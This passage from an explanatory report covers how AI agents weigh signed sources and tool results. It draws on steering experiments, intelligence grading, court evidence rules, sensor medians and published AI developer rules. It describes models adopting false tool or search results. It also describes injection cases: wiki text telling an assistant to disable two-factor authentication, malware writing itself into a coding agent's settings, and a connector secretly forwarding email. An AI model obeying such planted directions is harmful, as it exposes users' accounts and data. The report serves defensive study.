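| OLMo 3.1 32B | 83.4% | 64.0% | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% | 53.3% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 58.7% | 55.8% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

The effect on Qwen is far larger than that of any instruction or training method described above, though the tests were different. Kumar and Chopra chose the settings that worked best for each model, which may exaggerate the effects. A similar intervention, removing the direction for source notes, also worked when the false endorsement appeared in a retrieved document, which is closer to what an agent would encounter. It lowered agreement with the wrong answer by 22 to 31 points in the four models other than Gemma.

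Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that they did not test whether the models could still benefit from correct sources. They built the direction from correct and wrong endorsements together, so removing it should weaken the influence of both. In Gemma, they also computed separate directions for correct and wrong endorsements and found them nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

Such a loss could outweigh the benefit. Qwen answered about 75% of the trivia questions correctly without a note. If correct notes fix its wrong answers at the same rate as wrong notes spoil its right ones, notes would improve its accuracy whenever more than 75% of them were correct. Making the model ignore them would then lower its accuracy.

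Kumar and Chopra checked whether the models could still answer ordinary test questions, using 300 from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and 200 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +0.5 points, which could be chance. But with so few questions, the results are also compatible with losses of roughly 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. These tests measure general ability, not whether a model can still learn from a true report.

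### Steering away from false tool results

Yang and colleagues computed a different direction, using the difference between a model's activations after false and correct results from the code executor. This direction at least tries to separate true results from false ones. They added it to the activations at several strengths and tested each model on 100 new problems. The results for Qwen3 30B were:

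| Strength | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption of false results | Accuracy with false results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 40% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |

A weak push helped Qwen reject false results without affecting its use of correct ones. With the strongest push, Qwen accepted almost no false results but also got 90% of the problems wrong when the tool was right. A test with only false results would have made the strongest setting look best.

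The method worked less well in the other two models. In GPT-OSS 20B, applying it at full strength lowered adoption from 46% to 31%, but the share of runs without a usable answer rose from 23% to 41%. In Gemma 4 31B, adoption hardly changed. Accuracy with false results fell from 17% to 7% after a weak push but rose to 36% after a push in the opposite direction, so the direction does not just represent "this result is false".

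The activations may be more useful as a warning. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell false results from correct ones, using only runs in which the agent had accepted the result. In all three models, the classifier rated the false result as more suspicious than the correct one in at least 99% of pairs. Software could use such a signal to trigger a check without changing the model's answer, although they did not test that.

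The classifier has been tested only on arithmetic, where a model can often detect that a number is wrong. The model might not detect a false reply about batch 4417, because it has no information about whether the manufacturer has recalled the batch.

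## Established rules for weighing trusted sources

Intelligence officers, judges and engineers also have to rely on reports they cannot check themselves, and each profession has developed rules for doing so. Long use shows that a rule is workable, but not that it makes people's beliefs more accurate.

### Grading the source and the report separately

British naval intelligence introduced the Admiralty grading system, also called the NATO system, during the Second World War, and NATO members still use it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The labels below come from a 1971 US Army manual.

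| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An officer chooses the letter mainly by how often the source's earlier reports proved true, and the number by how well this report fits everything else the officer knows. The two choices should be independent.

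Suppose the manufacturer's recall service has nearly always been right, which earns it a B. It then reports a recall of every drug the manufacturer makes. The regulator lists no such recall, and the manufacturer's sales desk is still taking orders, so the report is a B5. Averaging the two ratings would give it nearly the same grade as an E1, such as a tip from a notorious hoaxer that the regulator has confirmed. The pharmacy can act on the E1 because the regulator's evidence is enough on its own. The B5 suggests a fault or an intruder at a normally good source, so somebody should phone the manufacturer before discarding any drugs.

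An officer can use grade F when a source's reliability cannot be judged and grade 6 when the accuracy of its information cannot be judged, so an unfamiliar source need not be graded as good or bad. But the system has no separate grade for authentication. The usual definition of an A source requires that there be no doubt about its authenticity, so a report sent with a stolen key could receive the key owner's good grade until somebody noticed the theft. An agent should therefore record the result of the signature check separately.

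### Whether officers keep the two grades apart

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. They judged which of two graded reports was more likely to be true, estimated how often a given letter would accompany a given number, and assigned probabilities to the grades. About a quarter treated the letter and the number as independent, while the rest expected them to match closely. The number influenced their estimates of a report's truth much more than the letter did. Each captain was fairly consistent, but the captains differed widely from one another, so "probably true" could mean different things to the officer who wrote it and the officer who read it.

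Samet also describes an army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in the 1960s. Officers graded fewer than half of the reports. Of the grades they gave, 87% were matching pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is reasonable because reliable sources tend to send true reports. B and 2 were also so common that at least 55% of the pairs would have matched even if officers had chosen the letter and number independently. The more serious problem is that readers learn very little from a grade that about three in four graded reports share.

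In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answers on the source about 15% of the time and on the information about 49% of the time. A step-by-step decision chart did not help.

The instruction to keep the grades independent is open to question. If the number is the probability that a report is true given all the evidence, the source's record should affect it. But a reader who then also adjusts for the letter will count that record twice. Bayes' rule suggests a cleaner division, in which the number is the probability of the claim before this report arrived and the letter indicates how far the report should shift that probability.

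Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that takes the source's record into account. The single probability would help a pharmacist decide whether to use a batch, but it would hide that a good source had reported something strange. Software can easily store both grades and the combined probability. None of these studies compared officers who used the system with officers who did not, so they show how people use the grades but not whether grading improves their conclusions.

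### Authentic documents and hearsay in US courts

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a document must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes this as a prima facie showing, one that suffices unless the other side rebuts it. How much weight the document deserves is a separate decision. For some electronic records, Rule 902 allows a written certificate in place of a witness, but the certificate establishes only that the record is authentic.

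Suppose a patient sues a hospital over an injection and offers the manufacturer's signed recall notice, which states that the batch contained glass. The signature helps show that the notice came from the manufacturer. But if the patient offers the notice to prove that the batch contained glass, it is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made the statement. The same notice is not hearsay if the patient offers it only to show that the hospital had been warned. The He and Yu specification makes a similar distinction when it stores a message as an attributed report.

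Two of the exceptions cover most official and commercial records. Rule 803(6) admits business records that someone with knowledge of the event made at about the time it happened, as a regular practice of the business. Rule 803(8) admits public records of an office's own activities and of matters its staff had a legal duty to observe and report, except for police observations in criminal cases. In civil cases it also admits factual findings from an authorised investigation, so the patient could probably use a regulator's inspection report on the glass. If the inspector had merely copied a nurse's complaint, the complaint would need its own exception.

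Under either exception, the other side can keep a record out by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. Courts therefore treat official records as trustworthy unless the other side shows otherwise. Even after a court admits a record, the jury may disbelieve it.

An agent could usefully ask the same questions about how a record came to exist. It should not copy the rule excluding hearsay, because nearly everything it reads is a statement by someone it cannot question. Courts seldom learn afterwards whether a record was true, so their experience provides little data on how accurate records are.

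Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose numerical thresholds for digital media. Before a court admits a file, they would require a likelihood ratio of at least 10 in favour of its authenticity. A ratio of 10 would raise a 1% probability to only about 9%, which suits a low bar for admission but would be a poor basis for belief. For military commanders, they propose a minimum probability that rises with the possible harm:

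| Response | Required probability that the media is authentic |
|---|---|
| Non-violent and reversible | 70% |
| Attack in an uninhabited area | 85% |
| Attack in a populated area | 95% |

If a file fell below the threshold, the commander would defer the decision rather than treat the file as fake. These proposals are not law, and they address only authenticity, so a file that met even the highest threshold could still show a staged scene.

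### Medians, limits and delays

Engineers often design systems assuming that some inputs will be wrong. One common method is to take the median, or middle value, of several feeds, such as signed readings from three sensors in a vaccine refrigerator that should stay between 2°C and 8°C.

| Situation | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | True temperature | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong value | 4.1 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
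| Two sensors share a broken probe | 4.2 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 4.2 |

All six readings in these two cases carry valid signatures. In the first case, sensor C's reading has a misplaced decimal point. The average of the three readings would be 16.5°C, and an agent that relied on it would throw away good vaccine. The error does not affect the median. In the second case, sensors A and B both relay readings from one probe that has stuck at 4.2°C, while sensor C has its own probe and correctly reports that the refrigerator has warmed up. The median is 4.2°C, so an agent that relied on it would disregard the only correct reading, and the hospital may go on using spoiled vaccine.

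A median of three feeds can tolerate one wrong value, and a median of five can tolerate two. If each sensor is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. If two of them share a probe, the median is wrong whenever that probe is, which is 2% of the time, the same as for a single signed feed.

A plausibility limit flags values that fall outside a set range or change too quickly. A range of −10°C to 30°C would catch the reading of 41.0 but not the probe stuck at 4.2. A range of 2°C to 8°C would wrongly reject the readings that show the refrigerator has failed. Software should respond to an implausible value by prompting a check, because silently substituting the last accepted value may hide a real emergency.

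A freshness limit rejects readings older than, say, ten minutes. The age has to be counted from when the measurement was taken, because a server can attach a new date to an old value, as the update to Aave's price cap did. When no fresh reading is available, the agent should treat the temperature as unknown and alert someone.

A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to discover a mistake. The hospital could stop using the vaccine at once but wait a day before destroying it. The delay helps only if somebody investigates in the meantime, and some systems cannot wait. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe a protective relay in a power grid that works on a four-millisecond cycle. One test for fake recordings, which looks for traces of the mains frequency, needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. Operators could use it to authenticate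 a spoken command, but it is too slow for the relay.

Hatami and colleagues conclude from their research survey that fake-detection software should not be the deciding factor in safety-critical systems. They recommend combining provenance with checks that readings are physically plausible. For the refrigerator, a steady 4.2°C would be suspicious if the compressor had drawn no power for six hours. Such a check can expose a shared fault that a median misses, because the power meter does not depend on the probe.

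### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

The AI developers' rules draw on the same ideas, but they mostly concern which instructions to follow. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives tool outputs, attached files and quoted text no authority by default. A user can delegate authority to them, sometimes implicitly. For example, a coding assistant asked to add a feature should normally follow the project's README file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that this implicit authority applies when it matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

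When a tool output contains instructions, the model should:

- ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task
- follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk
- ask the user about those that could have serious side effects and may or may not be intended
- otherwise make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its answer.

OpenAI also tells the model to consider where a text came from. A file of instructions for coding agents in the current project folder probably deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. However, location can mislead, because the malware in the TanStack attack copied itself into a coding agent's project settings.

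In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security updates on a company's internal wiki, but an intruder has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Although the user named this source, the assistant should notice that the directions contradict normal security practice and ask for confirmation before changing anything.

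Other rules in the document limit the damage from mistakes. The assistant should prefer reversible steps, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them, and should back up data before taking an irreversible one. It should also agree with the user on which tools it may use and how much it may spend. OpenAI warns against asking for approval too often, because users who must confirm every trivial step may get used to approving everything.

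These rules help less with false facts, since a false "yes" from the recall service contains no instruction to ignore. Anthropic's constitution for Claude addresses belief more directly by advising on which tools and websites to trust. OpenAI's advice on where a text came from could guide belief too, but does not specify how much one source should outweigh another. OpenAI has since updated its document twice. According to OpenAI, the August 2026 version clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The release notes list no change to the rules on tool outputs.

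Published rules are evidence of what a company wants, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its own. To measure compliance, OpenAI has GPT-5 Thinking score responses from 1 to 7 against written criteria. A high score would show that a model follows the rules, but not that the rules lead it to the right beliefs. GPT-5.4 was among the models that often adopted false search results in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

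### Three policies compared

The practices above suggest three policies for an agent. It can admit only authenticated inputs, judge the source and the content separately, or limit what any single input can trigger.

| Problem | Admit only authenticated inputs | Judge source and content separately | Limit what one input can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a reply | Stops it | Catches it if something looks wrong | Reduces the harm |
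| Somebody resends an old reply | Stops it if replies must answer a fresh challenge | Catches it if the date is visible | Reduces the harm |
| A clerk types the wrong batch number | Does not help | Catches it if another record disagrees | Reduces the harm |
| An intruder with a stolen key tells a plausible lie | Helps only after revocation | Usually misses it | Reduces the harm |
| Several sources copy one false report | Does not help | Catches it if somebody recorded the origin | Fails if each copy counts as a separate input |
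| A true warning arrives without a signature | Rejects it | Can use it | Can start a check |

The best argument for admitting only authenticated inputs is that ordinary software can enforce the rule before the language model reads anything, so persuasive wording doesn't help a forger. But the rule also blocks reports from people who have no credentials, such as a nurse who has seen glass in a vial.

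Judging source and content separately is the only one of these policies meant to distinguish true signed claims from false ones. It also lets the agent learn from the nurse. But the agent needs evidence beyond the reply itself, and it has to make a kind of judgement that both army officers and language models have made poorly in tests.

A limit on what one input can trigger works even when nobody realises the input is false. However, it also delays the response to true warnings. Nor does it correct the agent's belief, so an agent that only quarantines the batch may still tell the pharmacist, wrongly, that the manufacturer has recalled it. Limits have to cover access as well as actions. Hatami and colleagues mention a malicious update to a program that connected AI agents to email. The updated program secretly sent an attacker a copy of every message it processed. Restricting where the program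 could send data might have stopped this, whereas restricting what an email could make the agent do would not have.

We can use the pharmacy figures to roughly compare the costs of judging content and requiring signatures. Suppose the agent asks about 10,000 batches, with the same costs and the same rates of recall, forgery, intrusion and honest error as in the earlier calculations. Forgers and intruders still always say "yes". An agent that judges content rejects 60% of the false "yes" replies and 10% of the true ones. An agent that requires signatures discards forgeries and obtains the source's own reply.

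| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Believe every reply | 12,830 |
| Judge the content, without signatures | 6,220 |
| Require a signature, then believe the reply | 3,150 |
| Require a signature and judge the content | 2,360 |
| Let a "yes" trigger only a quarantine and a check, without signatures | 1,540 |
| Require a signature, and let a "yes" trigger only a quarantine and a check | 590 |

With these figures, the limit on action saves more than either of the other policies alone. Signatures are still useful because they cut the number of checks from about 1,360 to about 390. Judging the content would not improve on the last row, because even a suspicious signed "yes" has about a 5% chance of being true, which is enough to justify a check. Judgement matters more when no quick check is available, where it lowers the figure from 3,150 to 2,360.

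The ranking could change if checks were expensive or unreliable, or if intruders tried to hide recalls. A false "no" does not trigger a quarantine, so the limit in the table does not stop it. To guard against false "no" replies, the pharmacy would also have to treat giving the drug to a patient as irreversible. For example, it could require a second, independent source before releasing any batch that a staff member has questioned.
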